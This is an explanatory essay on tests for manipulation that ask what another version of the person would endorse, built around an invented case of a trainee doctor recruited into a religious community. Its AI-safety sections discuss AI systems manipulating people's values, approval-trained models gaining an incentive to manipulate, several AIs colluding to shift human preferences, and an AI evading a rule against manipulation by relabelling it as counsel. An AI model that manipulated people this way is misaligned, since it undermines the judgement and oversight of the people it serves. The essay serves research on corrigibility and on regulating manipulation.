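# Testing for manipulation by asking what another version of the person would endorse

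## What manipulation is, and why ask another version of the person

Manipulation is objectionable influence over a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Examples include guilt trips and the slow undermining of someone's trust in their own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from acceptable influence, which raises the practical question of how to tell whether a particular influence is manipulative. Asking the person who was influenced can fail, because a thorough manipulator may change what that person values, and they may then sincerely approve of what happened. One proposed remedy is to ask what another version of the same person would endorse, such as the one who never met the manipulator. The main alternative is to let the actual person judge, but only after informed reflection.

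### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three rough groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy Coke without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising probably does not work like that, and most tactics called manipulative leave the target able to think, so defenders of the account have loosened it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. It is hard to fit nagging under this definition, since its targets usually notice it. A still looser definition, covering any non-rational influence, includes too much, such as a frightening picture in an anti-smoking campaign or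 a good suit at a job interview.

A rival account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a faulty mental state in the target. In *Othello*, Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. A manipulator can also induce guilt out of proportion to the offence, or fix someone's attention on a minor risk. Supporters of the account disagree about whether a state counts as faulty by the manipulator's own opinion or by the facts. Nagging and emotional blackmail are problems for this account too, because neither needs to induce a faulty state.

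On one view, manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is unconvinced about the drug and could refuse it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Few people defend the view that all manipulation is pressure. Most who write about pressure hold only that some manipulation works this way.

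Philosophers have tried to unify the field in several ways. In 1978, Joel Rudinow described manipulation as either deception or playing on a person's weakness, which leaves open what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, which is a faulty mental state in the case of trickery and a weak-willed choice in the case of pressure. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no strict definition will succeed, and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) looks at how the influencer chose the method. On this view, manipulators want an effect and are indifferent to whether their method shows the target any reasons. A politician who gives voters rational arguments only because such arguments win elections would count as a manipulator, however good the arguments are.

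To apply one of these accounts, an assessor must first settle a contested question, such as which emotions fit a situation or what it takes to show someone a reason. A test based on the person's own verdict is appealing because its standards come from the person, not the assessor.

All the examples so far, apart from the imaginary advertisement, are everyday manipulation. In debates about free will, the word usually refers to the more drastic global manipulation, in which someone rewrites most of a person's values at once, as by brain surgery. Philosophers commonly think that this deprives the victim of free will. A guilt trip leaves nearly all of the target's values in place, so the target can object the next morning, whereas a victim of global manipulation has few or none of the original values left on which to base an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people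 have explored how everyday and global manipulation relate. The difficult cases for any test fall between the two, when ordinary conversation, kept up for long enough, changes a great deal of what a person values.

### Mara, and the trouble with approval

In an invented case of that kind, a trainee doctor named Mara has a series of talks over six months with a recruiter for a religious community. She then leaves medicine to join the community, and says she is glad.

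We can't tell from this description whether the recruiter manipulated her, because she could have ended up glad either way. The recruiter may have answered her questions honestly and left her to decide. Or the recruiter may have exaggerated the misery of hospital life, or turned cold whenever she spoke of going back to it.

The literature on nudges describes this problem unusually precisely. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice, such as listing the healthy dish first, that steers people without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection by the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein, and imagines someone who prefers a child-free life but whom the government nudges into adopting. Bonding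 with the child reverses that preference, and the new parent is delighted with the nudge, so it passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. Yet the government steered this person towards a goal the person did not have, knowing that the person's goals would change.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that for life-changing experiences the criterion may not single out any option, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Had Mara stayed in medicine, she might now be a contented doctor. If she would approve of either life once she was living it, her approval is weak evidence about how she came to lead this one.

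An influence isn't suspect merely because it changes what a person values. Medical training presumably changed Mara too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reject counting any significant departure from a person's initial state as harm, because people change without being manipulated and many changes do them good. A program that picks the order of mathematics exercises would be useless if it had no influence on its students, and a student can ask for that influence. An influence that benefits someone can still be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into a class that opens new careers to her and improves her capacity for critical reflection. Despite these benefits, it may be that the teacher should have found an honest way to persuade her.

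The same difficulty arises in AI policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish manipulation, which pursues a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. They add that the distinction is contentious in practice. The experiments they review generally measure only how far people's stated agreement with a claim moves after exposure to AI-generated content. In one, with 2,190 participants, short conversations with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. Bengio and colleagues call this arguably beneficial, but a successful manipulator also wants a lasting change of mind, so durability cannot show that an endorsement is authentic.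 AI developers face a further complication because they train language models partly on human approval. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation, which makes approval a poor check on the system.

### The four parts of the test

Anyone who judges an influence by the verdict of some version of the person has to specify four things: the influence, which version of the person evaluates it, the conditions under which that version judges, and the rule for interpreting the verdict.

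The question put to Mara has to describe how she was influenced, because she could love life in the community and still resent how the recruiter got her there. Pettigrew makes a similar point about nudges. People who want to make their own mistakes may be glad of a choice without being glad that someone nudged them into it. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) gives the example of a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when, unknown to either of them, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still demand compensation for the soaked belongings. Chwang thinks that consent given after the fact can carry moral weight, but ties it to not minding what the other person did, which is different from gratitude. Mara should therefore be asked whether she accepts what the recruiter did, including the methods used, rather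 than whether she is glad.

The evaluating self is the version of the person whose verdict on the influence counts. Mara offers at least four candidates:

- Mara before the talks. She really existed, and the recruiter had not yet had any effect on her values. She also knew next to nothing about the community.
- Mara had she never met the recruiter. She is as old as the actual Mara and has spent the six months in some other way, which someone has to specify.
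- Mara with a different temperament, more sceptical, say, or less lonely. If she would have objected, that may expose a weakness on which the recruiter played. It may also show only that a different sort of person wants different things.
- Mara fully informed, who did join, but who knows everything relevant about the community and about the recruiter's aims and methods.

Thaler and Sunstein's test, as Pettigrew reconstructs it, depends on what the person would say if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and computing power, and no irrational habits of thought. No human being can meet these conditions, so the test is hypothetical. It also brings back some of the contested judgements that an appeal to the person seemed to avoid. Pettigrew discusses a nudge to raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. If the saver cares little about life after retirement, whether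 they would approve under ideal conditions depends on whether the idealisation removes this attitude, and theorists disagree about whether the attitude is irrational. A weaker standard, "semi-ideal conditions", requires only that someone has shown the person the available relevant information and given them adequate time to deliberate.

The test's result depends partly on how the answers are interpreted. A single objection might condemn an influence or only count against it, and if several selves answer, their answers have to be combined. One simple rule is that the person must approve both before and after the influence. This blocks the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew shows that it lets other bad nudges through. Suppose a person values a future as a parent at 128 and a child-free future at 120, and that after adopting, these values would fall to 12 and 8. The person prefers parenthood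 at both times, so the nudge passes, and they end up in a life they barely value.

Pettigrew's remedy is to score each possible life by a weighted average of the values that the person's successive selves in that life would place on it. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The child-free life, in which the person's values never change, scores 120, so the nudge fails.

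The nudge is acceptable by the same arithmetic, however, in the case of the delighted parent. This person starts out valuing parenthood at 8 and the child-free life at 12, and values parenthood at 128 after adopting. The average for parenthood is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, well above 12, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge, provided that the average also favours adoption afterwards. This is worrying in a test for manipulation. With these numbers, any weight above one thirtieth on the future self tips the earlier average towards adoption because the new attachment is so intense, and a skilled recruiter produces just this kind of intense attachment. Pettigrew does allow the present self to ignore a future self whose values it finds morally abhorrent, and to give little weight to one that feels alien. That protects Mara only if she would have seen the community's members that way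 before the talks.

The two main approaches also differ in which self does the evaluating. A counterfactual-self test judges an influence by the verdict of a self the person could have been but is not, such as the Mara who never met the recruiter. Reflective endorsement is approval by the actual person after considering a desire, choice or influence and where it came from. Some versions rely on second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. Both approaches can be hypothetical, since the actual Mara may never reflect, so the difference lies in whose values are used to judge. Asking what Mara would think if fully informed is a form of reflective endorsement, as long as the Mara who joined receives the information and does the judging. Asking what Mara would have thought before the talks fits neither approach neatly. That earlier Mara did exist, but she never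 considered the question, so someone has to reconstruct her answer much as they would for a self who never existed.

The actual Mara knows what life in the community is like, but the recruiter may have given her the values she uses to judge it. The Mara who never met the recruiter is free of that influence, but never having met the recruiter also means she has no first-hand knowledge of the life she is judging. It also isn't obvious why the actual Mara should defer to her.

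## Comparing the person with the self who was never influenced

The Mara who never met the recruiter is a natural evaluating self to start with, because the recruiter had no chance to tamper with her. To consult her, an assessor first fixes a baseline, the course of events without the influence. The assessor then works out what Mara would have wanted under that baseline and compares it with what she wants now. Finally, the assessor describes the recruiter's conduct to this unexposed Mara and asks whether she accepts it.

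A difference between the two Maras shows only that the recruiter had an effect, and honest talks might have changed her just as much. The test still needs its last step, because that is the only one in which the unexposed Mara can object to the methods.

### Choosing the baseline

Without the recruiter, Mara would have spent the evenings they talked doing something else. She might have studied, or she might have seen an old friend who had given up medicine and thought Mara should too. An assessor who wants to know what difference the recruiter made should presumably use whatever would really have happened, even if that includes seeing the friend.

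Another option is to remove only the recruiter's methods and compare Mara with a version of herself who had the same number of talks with an honest recruiter. The choice of comparison can decide the case. If honest talks would also have persuaded her, the test finds a large change when the comparison is a life with no recruiter, but none when it is the honest talks, even if the actual recruiter lied to her from start to finish.

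The unexposed Mara can also differ from Mara as she was before the talks, though the two are easy to confuse, because people change in six months for all sorts of reasons. Suppose that in January, before the first conversation, Mara was set on becoming a surgeon, but that a miserable spring on a surgical ward would have changed her mind with or without the recruiter. By July the unexposed Mara is drafting her resignation. The January Mara would say the recruiter took a surgeon away from her life's work, while the unexposed Mara of July would say he only suggested where to go next. They can also disagree the other way round. If Mara was lonely in January, she might have welcomed the recruiter, while the unexposed Mara has since made friends on the ward and finds the idea appalling.

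Mara may have left messages or a diary from January that show what she wanted then. But comparing her with her January self attributes to the recruiter the effects of everything that happened to her in half a year. Comparing her with the Mara who reached July without the recruiter's influence isolates the recruiter's contribution, which is what an accusation of manipulation is about. The wishes of that uninfluenced Mara are harder to establish, because experiments can at best estimate how people like her turn out on average.

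The person and the self who was never influenced differ more as time passes. A minute into the first conversation they are still practically the same person, and one proposal from AI research makes use of this early similarity.

### Penalising an AI for changing someone's values

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible AI must not get its way by manipulating the people in charge, so Harms needed a measure of manipulation. His baseline is the "null policy", under which the AI does nothing. He compares the values a person would probably have if the AI acted as planned with the values they would probably have under the null policy. A similarity score *s* runs from 1, when the two probability distributions are identical, down to 0,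 when they don't overlap. The measure is then

manipulation = (1 + *d*) / *s* − 1,

where *d* is the power the person loses relative to the null policy, or zero if they lose none. Power here means, roughly, how far the person's actions bring about what they value.

In a simplified version of Mara's case, an AI replaces the recruiter and she can have only two possible sets of values, medical or religious. She has a 90% chance of ending up with medical values if the AI does nothing, and a 10% chance if it talks to her. Harms suggests computing *s* as e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76, so *s* is about 0.17. If Mara loses no power, the AI's manipulation score is about 4.8. An AI that only lowered the chance of medical values from 90% to 80%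 would score about 0.05.

The similarity score doesn't depend on how the AI talked to Mara. The unexposed Mara serves as a benchmark and nobody asks her opinion, so the procedure ends at the third step. Harms offered it as a stopgap and acknowledged that it would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy with someone. He has since discarded the wider formalism after finding that its way of measuring power could reward an AI for ruining the world, but that flaw doesn't affect the comparison of values.

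Doing nothing is also a strange baseline when other people are trying to influence the person. If a human recruiter would have won Mara over in the AI's absence, an AI that protects her moves her away from the null-policy Mara and incurs a penalty. Harms acknowledged that, in the extreme, the AI might have to manipulate her on behalf of the people it kept out. Over longer periods, people would presumably replace an AI that did nothing with a different AI, so the original would have a reason to copy whatever effect its replacement would have had on their values.

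Harms's repair shortens the counterfactual. In this version, the AI flips a quantum coin every minute, with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that it freezes for that minute. The baseline is what the person's values would be if it had just frozen. The AI can now build someone a fortress against outside manipulators on request, because a minute's pause in the work would hardly affect their values. But such a short counterfactual makes the unexposed self almost the same as the earlier self, and the baseline keeps moving. In the fifth month, Mara is compared with a version of herself who has already absorbed four months of talks. A patient manipulator can therefore change her values gradually without moving them far from the baseline in any single minute.

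### Averaging over the selves a person might have become

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, takes a different approach. Most of the report is about getting an AI to reveal honestly what it knows, but an appendix called "Avoiding subtle manipulation" deals with a problem that honest answers might not cover. The appendix is part of a plan in which an AI acts on the conclusions that people will reach after long deliberation, with each day's self handing over to a next-day self they trust. Someone who manipulates the later selves therefore changes the standard by which the AI judges its own actions.

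Their example is a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing in those five years of deliberation looks wrong, to the viewer or to anyone checking. But beforehand, the viewer had no strong preference among the many advertisements that might have come on. Each would have led to a different future self, and all of these selves except the one who saw the advertisement actually shown think a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad. The proposal is therefore to average over all the futures that looked equally good in advance, which doesn't require anyone to know how the manipulation worked or even that it happened.

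Similarly, in January Mara had no reason to prefer meeting this recruiter to meeting a colleague with a spare concert ticket. Each chance meeting she might have had would have led to a different version of her six months later. If nearly all of those versions would be dismayed by life in the community, the approval of the one who joined counts for little.

This procedure gets as far as the fourth step. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that it might be easier for an AI to make future people contented than to serve them well. They would therefore separate the human who evaluates a world from the humans living in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. People in one possible future would judge another by asking the AI what happens there. The unexposed selves would then act as judges as well as a benchmark.

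The appendix also rules out the default course of events as the baseline, because a skilled manipulator may be part of it. The recruiter, for example, was already on the way in January. The range of alternatives must therefore include other actions that possible adversaries might have taken, and their effects are hard to compute. An AI that chooses by weighing its own possible actions already predicts their consequences, but predicting what would have happened if other agents had chosen differently may remain an open problem even if the rest of the report's programme succeeds.

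It is also not settled how much weight each possible self should get. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), an essay on whether anyone can define manipulation precisely, worked through an example. An AI can give someone experiences that make them care more about cats relative to dogs, or the reverse, and each experience has half the force of the one before. If the available experiences are symmetrical, the possible future selves spread out evenly around the person's present view, and their average doesn't change. If there is instead a single powerful experience that favours cats, and the selves who have it get the same weight as the selves who never do, the person should move halfway towards cats. If the experience is so elaborate that it deserves less weight, the person should move less. How much an AI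 may change someone's values therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

Averaging can also go wrong without any manipulator. Suppose that humans can think straight only in air of a particular composition and pressure, and that in any other air they slowly go mad. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, so averaging over them would make madness the proper outcome of deliberation. Christiano and colleagues reply that the average is only a presumption, which someone can overturn by arguing that a particular situation is the one most like the conditions to which humans are adapted. This seems right, but the baseline is then no longer a neutral fact about what would have happened. Somebody must decide which unusual conditions people need to think well, and these might include a long education, which is also unusual among all the lives a person might have led.

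### True facts and good arguments

Byrnes objected to Harms's comparison because plain, true facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake, not the plans that serve them. In his view, an AI may tell him that the shop is closed, which will make him drop his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. In his second example, he was driving home and learned that an accident had closed the road through a small town. He took a detour through the country, which changed his plan but not his values. Byrnes accepted the point and noted that his original objection might be overstated.

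The reply avoids counting everyday information against the AI, but it has drawbacks. If the stories about pigs are true, many people would say that someone who cares more about pigs after hearing them has learned something, yet the comparison still counts the change against the AI. The comparison can also miss lies. Suppose Mara wants above all to help sick people, and the recruiter falsely tells her that the community runs a large clinic. The lie doesn't change her terminal values, so comparing them doesn't detect it. Harms's formula would have to catch the lie through its other term, as a loss of power, because the deceived Mara's actions no longer bring about what she values.

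The line between values and plans may also be hard to find in a real person. It may be unclear whether Mara wanted to be a doctor for its own sake, to help people, or to be like her mother. Byrnes, who works on AI modelled loosely on the brain, adds that the distinction is too abstract to use in any method he knows of for giving such an AI its goals.

Averaging over possible selves has the same difficulty with good arguments. A reader of the Alignment Research Center's report asked Christiano why the method wouldn't filter out a friend's good arguments for changing one's values along with a manipulator's bad ones. Christiano answered that it would, because if all went well it would filter out anything in the environment that significantly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wants it. Food is safe, for instance, because people specifically want food rather than some random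 arrangement of atoms. They can also have preferences about which arguments to hear. But the method doesn't help someone who can't tell whether a friend is being helpful or manipulative. Christiano mentioned precautions such as talking only to people one trusts, or reflecting alone until one is wise enough to judge who is safe. The reader concluded that the method was less ambitious than it had seemed, since it was never meant to block manipulation while letting helpful arguments through.

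False alarms may be acceptable in a safety device, but they are a serious defect in a test for whether the recruiter manipulated Mara.

The verdict of the unexposed Mara helps somewhat, but she has to hear the recruiter's arguments to judge them. A good argument may then convince her, and she would no longer be unexposed. If the assessor tells her only that some argument changed her counterpart's mind, she can't say whether it was any good. Her verdict is more useful when an influence loses its force once it is described. If she reads that the recruiter went silent for a week whenever her counterpart mentioned her patients, she can recognise the tactic without feeling the silence. The paperclip advertisement is a harder case by design, because nobody can see how it works even afterwards.

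### When a second manipulator is waiting

Suppose that another member of the community works on Mara's ward and would have begun the same campaign if the recruiter had not started first. The Mara who never met the recruiter would then have joined too. She does not differ from the actual Mara in this respect, so the recruiter is cleared. If the colleague had acted instead, the colleague would have been cleared by the same reasoning. Philosophers of causation call this pattern preemption, and it is a problem for any definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

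The reader who questioned Christiano had started with a more elaborate version, in which several AIs whose goals humans don't share might agree to promote a blend of those goals. Most of the advertisements a person could have seen would then push the same way, which would shift the average over possible selves. Using the test would give the AIs another reason to make the agreement. Christiano observed that two AIs are enough to cause the problem if one succeeds whenever the other fails. He proposed varying all of their decisions together instead of one AI's at a time. He didn't know whether this was realistic, but he thought it was not much harder than varying a single decision, which is already difficult. He also conceded that the possibility of several manipulators pushing in one direction was not very far-fetched.

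On this approach the assessor considers all the ways the recruiter and the colleague could have behaved. In most combinations they make small talk with Mara, answer her questions honestly, or ignore her, and she stays in medicine. The difference reappears, but only because many of the alternatives don't involve recruiting her. Christiano explained that he had in mind the other advertisements the AI considered before settling on the one that worked, not an AI with different goals. If the recruiter and the colleague each considered a dozen ways of bringing Mara in, and most would have succeeded, varying their choices will show very little. The assessor then has to imagine them wanting something else. When a whole industry uses the same techniques, the assessor has to imagine a world without that industry, and can do little more than guess what Mara would have wanted there.

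### The influences that came before

Other people have influenced the unexposed Mara too. If her parents, both doctors, sulked for days whenever she talked about any other career, her horror at the community may come largely from their manipulation, and the recruiter may have loosened its hold on her. An assessor could also remove the parents' pressure from the baseline, then the teachers' and the friends', but there is no obvious place to stop before infancy, when Mara had no values to consult.

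"Never influenced" can therefore only mean never influenced by this recruiter. This comparison is enough to find out what the recruiter changed, but it gives us no reason to think that the displaced values were any better founded than their replacements. Averaging over many futures doesn't help if they all branch off in January, because all those Maras grew up with the same parents.

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests averaging over all the ways a person's values might legitimately develop, and using the resulting values to decide which of those ways are legitimate. This is openly circular, but the commenter hopes the process will settle into a stable answer, as some circular definitions in mathematics do. However, if a manipulator has thoroughly changed a person's values, the process might settle just as firmly on the manipulator's answer.

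### Does manipulation mean anything precise?

Byrnes has a more basic objection, which applies whatever the baseline. In Byrnes's account, people experience their own desires as causing their actions without being caused by anything else, and the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on this experience. To decide whether someone acted freely, we trace the causes of the action back to a person's will. The action was free if that will is their own, and manipulated if it is someone else's. When Bob lies about what a button does and a victim presses it, we say the button went down because of what Bob wanted.

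A person's wants have causes in upbringing, biology and earlier conversations, so tracing them back doesn't lead to an uncaused will. For example, an empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, which makes people want food, and someone who learns this may feel slightly like a puppet. The better an observer can explain a person's wants, the less room there is for an uncaused will behind them. Byrnes adds that people choose their words partly according to taste, calling an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none useful for building safe AI.

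An AI that predicts people very well would understand their deepest desires as effects of circumstances it could alter. The practical worry is that it might obey a rule against manipulation while gradually changing what people want and calling this helpful counsel. Humans who are good at influencing others already tend to describe their influence as help. Byrnes points out that the famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and that nobody sells it as a guide to manipulation.

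If this is right, it counts against the idea that the unexposed Mara is the free one, since she is also the product of causes, only different ones. But the comparison itself doesn't require an uncaused will. Whether Mara would have stayed in medicine without the recruiter is an ordinary causal question, like whether a plant would have survived without the frost. Byrnes's argument doesn't affect the first three steps, but it weakens the last by adding to the doubt about why the actual Mara should defer to the unexposed one.

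Several commenters thought that Byrnes had given up on the concept too soon. One described deception without mentioning free will. One agent has some preferences, a second tells it falsehoods that predictably give it false beliefs, and the first acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the second. Another commenter pointed to control theory, the mathematics of systems such as thermostats, which lets us say that a system is steering towards some state and ask what caused it to do so, without any mystery about where its goal came from. Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday idea can be close to a well-defined one, and that it is pointless to argue over whether the well-defined idea is what people really meant. The free-will argument was meant to show that we can't assume a precise definition exists.

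The commenter's account of deception seems to survive Byrnes's argument. It works because deception makes the victim's beliefs false but leaves their preferences fixed, so we can check the resulting action against those preferences. When a manipulator changes the preferences, we have no similarly fixed standard to check against, and that is the case for which anyone would want to consult another version of the person.

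A further reply addresses changes of that kind using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, the principle that people should normally defer to their own future opinions. If I learned that tomorrow I would be 80% confident of rain, I should be 80% confident now. There are exceptions, such as opinions people will hold when drunk or after someone has systematically undermined their hold on reality. The commenter calls a process of changing one's mind "legitimate" when it respects the principle, and would have an AI avoid illegitimate changes. Many people refuse heroin on these grounds, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more.

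The January Mara now has to say whether she would trust a self who had been through six months of talks like these, instead of providing values to compare with the July ones. This avoids one of the problems above, because she can welcome honest arguments in advance without knowing where they will lead. It still depends on her knowing what the talks will be like and on her trust being well placed, and a plausible recruiter influences both her expectations and her trust. The commenter doesn't claim to have defined legitimacy, and expects the full answer to be as complicated as human values.

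### The comparison in European law

Lawmakers have not waited for a precise definition. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, and part of the provision asks what people would otherwise have decided. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
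- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

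The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets this and the Act's other prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

Suppose the recruiter had been a chatbot. The third condition concerns Mara's decision to leave medicine, not her values. It doesn't require anyone to approve or disapprove, before or after the decision, so her sincere happiness in the community would not by itself excuse the company behind the chatbot. In this respect the law avoids the difficulty that led people to ask what other selves would endorse.

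Its second condition also avoids the problem of good arguments. A chatbot that gave Mara accurate information might well lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, but it would have used none of the listed techniques. The comparison gives the right result only because the law separately specifies which techniques are suspect. Some are easy to name. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists images that flash by too fast for conscious notice, sounds too faint to hear, and misdirection. For the rest, an assessor still has to decide what makes a technique "purposefully manipulative", a contested question that the comparison with another self was meant to avoid.

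The harm condition excludes many of the remaining cases. According to Arthur Cox, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and depends on severity and context, among other things. A chatbot that manipulated Mara into buying a scarf probably wouldn't meet this condition. It is much less clear whether she suffers significant harm by giving up a medical career for a life she says she loves, and her approval may again count as evidence on that question.

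The provision also needs a baseline, and the word "otherwise" allows more than one. If it means "without this chatbot", the company could argue that a rival's chatbot would have recruited Mara anyway. It can also mean "with her ability to make an informed decision intact", which fits better with the preceding words about impairment. The assessor would then imagine Mara without the impairment, whatever its source, and the rival chatbot would be no defence. The company could still show that this condition is not met by proving that honest talks would have led Mara to the same decision.

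## Asking a self with different values

A Mara who never met the recruiter would still have the same doctor parents, the same loneliness and the same habit of trusting people who sound certain. If one of these traits made her easy to recruit, the unexposed Mara may see nothing wrong when she hears what the recruiter did. A stronger version of the counterfactual-self test removes the recruiter and also gives the Mara who evaluates a different temperament, a different upbringing or different values.

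A case in *Becoming authentic* (Mortimer, 2025) shows the appeal of asking a self with different values. Hana is in her late teens. Her parents and community have always controlled her, and when she thinks about it, even her deepest values feel like something they imposed. If an assessor asks Hana whether her upbringing was acceptable, she will answer with the outlook it gave her. A Hana from a different family wouldn't have that outlook and might recognise the control at once.

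A version of the person who was raised differently would be free of the bias from the original upbringing, but she would have a new one, because she wouldn't have chosen her outlook either. Mortimer's Hana faces a version of this problem when she plans her escape. If she goes abroad because of values her parents gave her, they are still steering her, but if she ignores those values, she has little left to base a decision on.

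### Which self to ask

Suppose the recruiter told Mara nothing but the truth and never pressed her. A Mara who grew up believing that all religious recruiters are predators would still object. Now suppose the recruiter lied from start to finish. A Mara who thinks that saving a soul excuses any lie would accept it. Mara could have become either of these people, and this leads to the selection problem:

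1. For almost any influence, honest or not, some self the person could have been would accept it and another would object.
2. The mere existence of an approving or objecting self therefore reveals nothing about the influence. The result depends on the rule that picks the self.
3. That rule needs a defence of its own. The defence can't be that the chosen self gives the right verdict, because the test was supposed to supply the verdict.

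A few rules for choosing which self to ask are still worth trying. An assessor might ask the self most like the actual Mara. This keeps the answer recognisably hers, but a self who shares nearly all her values also shares nearly all her blind spots. A less similar self is more independent of the recruiter but has less claim to speak for her, and similarity alone doesn't tell the assessor how different that self should be.

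A more promising rule, because it resembles a controlled experiment, is to change only the trait the recruiter relied on. If Mara was lonely, the assessor asks a Mara who is otherwise the same but has plenty of friends. But someone who has just eaten will turn down a meal, and that doesn't show that the cook took advantage of everyone who accepted one. Loneliness can be a weakness for a recruiter to exploit, and it can also be a good reason to join a community. To decide which it was for Mara, the assessor needs a view about when it is fair to appeal to someone's needs, and could have used that view to judge the recruiter directly.

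Letting the selves choose the rule doesn't help, because the devout Mara will think devotion makes people see clearly and the sceptical Mara will think doubt does. Requiring every self within Mara's reach to agree avoids choosing among them, but someone still has to decide which selves are within reach.

### Advisers who know more

Philosophers have worked for decades on a related question: what makes a life go well for the person living it. Ideal-adviser theories refine the attractive answer that it goes well when the person gets what they want. Because people can want things by mistake, these theories say that what is good for someone is what a better-placed version of that person would want for them. They don't try to define manipulation, but like the test for it, they have to choose which version of the person to ask and explain why anyone should listen to that version.

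Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country, craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances and makes no errors about means and ends. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids. The test does not use what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself in his own position, because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, while Lonnie badly needs some.

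Michael Smith used a similar adviser in the 1990s to explain what people have reason to do. In an example he took from Gary Watson, a squash player longs to hit his opponent with the racket after a humiliating defeat. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would lash out if he got that close, so he should take his rational self's advice to keep away instead of copying what it would do. The adviser can therefore be much calmer or wiser than the person and still allow for the person's faults. Christian Tarsney has since adapted the adviser model to manipulation by AI.

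Lonnie-Plus differs from Lonnie mainly in what he knows. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how hard it is to limit the changes to knowledge. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so it seems right to correct her belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so it seems right to fill in what he doesn't know. But someone can know a great deal about opera and not want to go until they have heard some, or had some musical training. And a shy person may have no wish to do stand-up comedy, yet would love it if they were bolder. Each step corrects something that looks like a mistake, and the last corrects the person's character.

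Cathy's beliefs need correcting where they are false, but Noggle can find no comparable standard for correcting character traits that doesn't assume an answer about what makes a life good. If he became more spiritual, a life of meditation might appeal to him, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for business school. The dispute in Mara's case is mostly about which traits would be improvements. An assessor who imagines a better Mara as more spiritual will probably clear the recruiter, and one who imagines her as more worldly probably won't.

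David Enoch has questioned whether the theory should take even the early steps. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. But if a person's desires are what make things good for that person, improved desires have nothing to track, so there seems to be no reason to improve them. Sobel (2009) answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information gives people an accurate idea of what an option would be like. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the taster cleanses their palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each, and nobody running the test looks ahead to the answer they want.

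Sobel's reply seems right, and it supports telling Mara everything about the community, but it gives no reason to consult a version of her with different values instead. The ice-cream test also suggests that anyone who does consult a different self should, at a minimum, not choose that self for its expected answer, as an assessor would by picking the sceptical Mara because she is bound to object.

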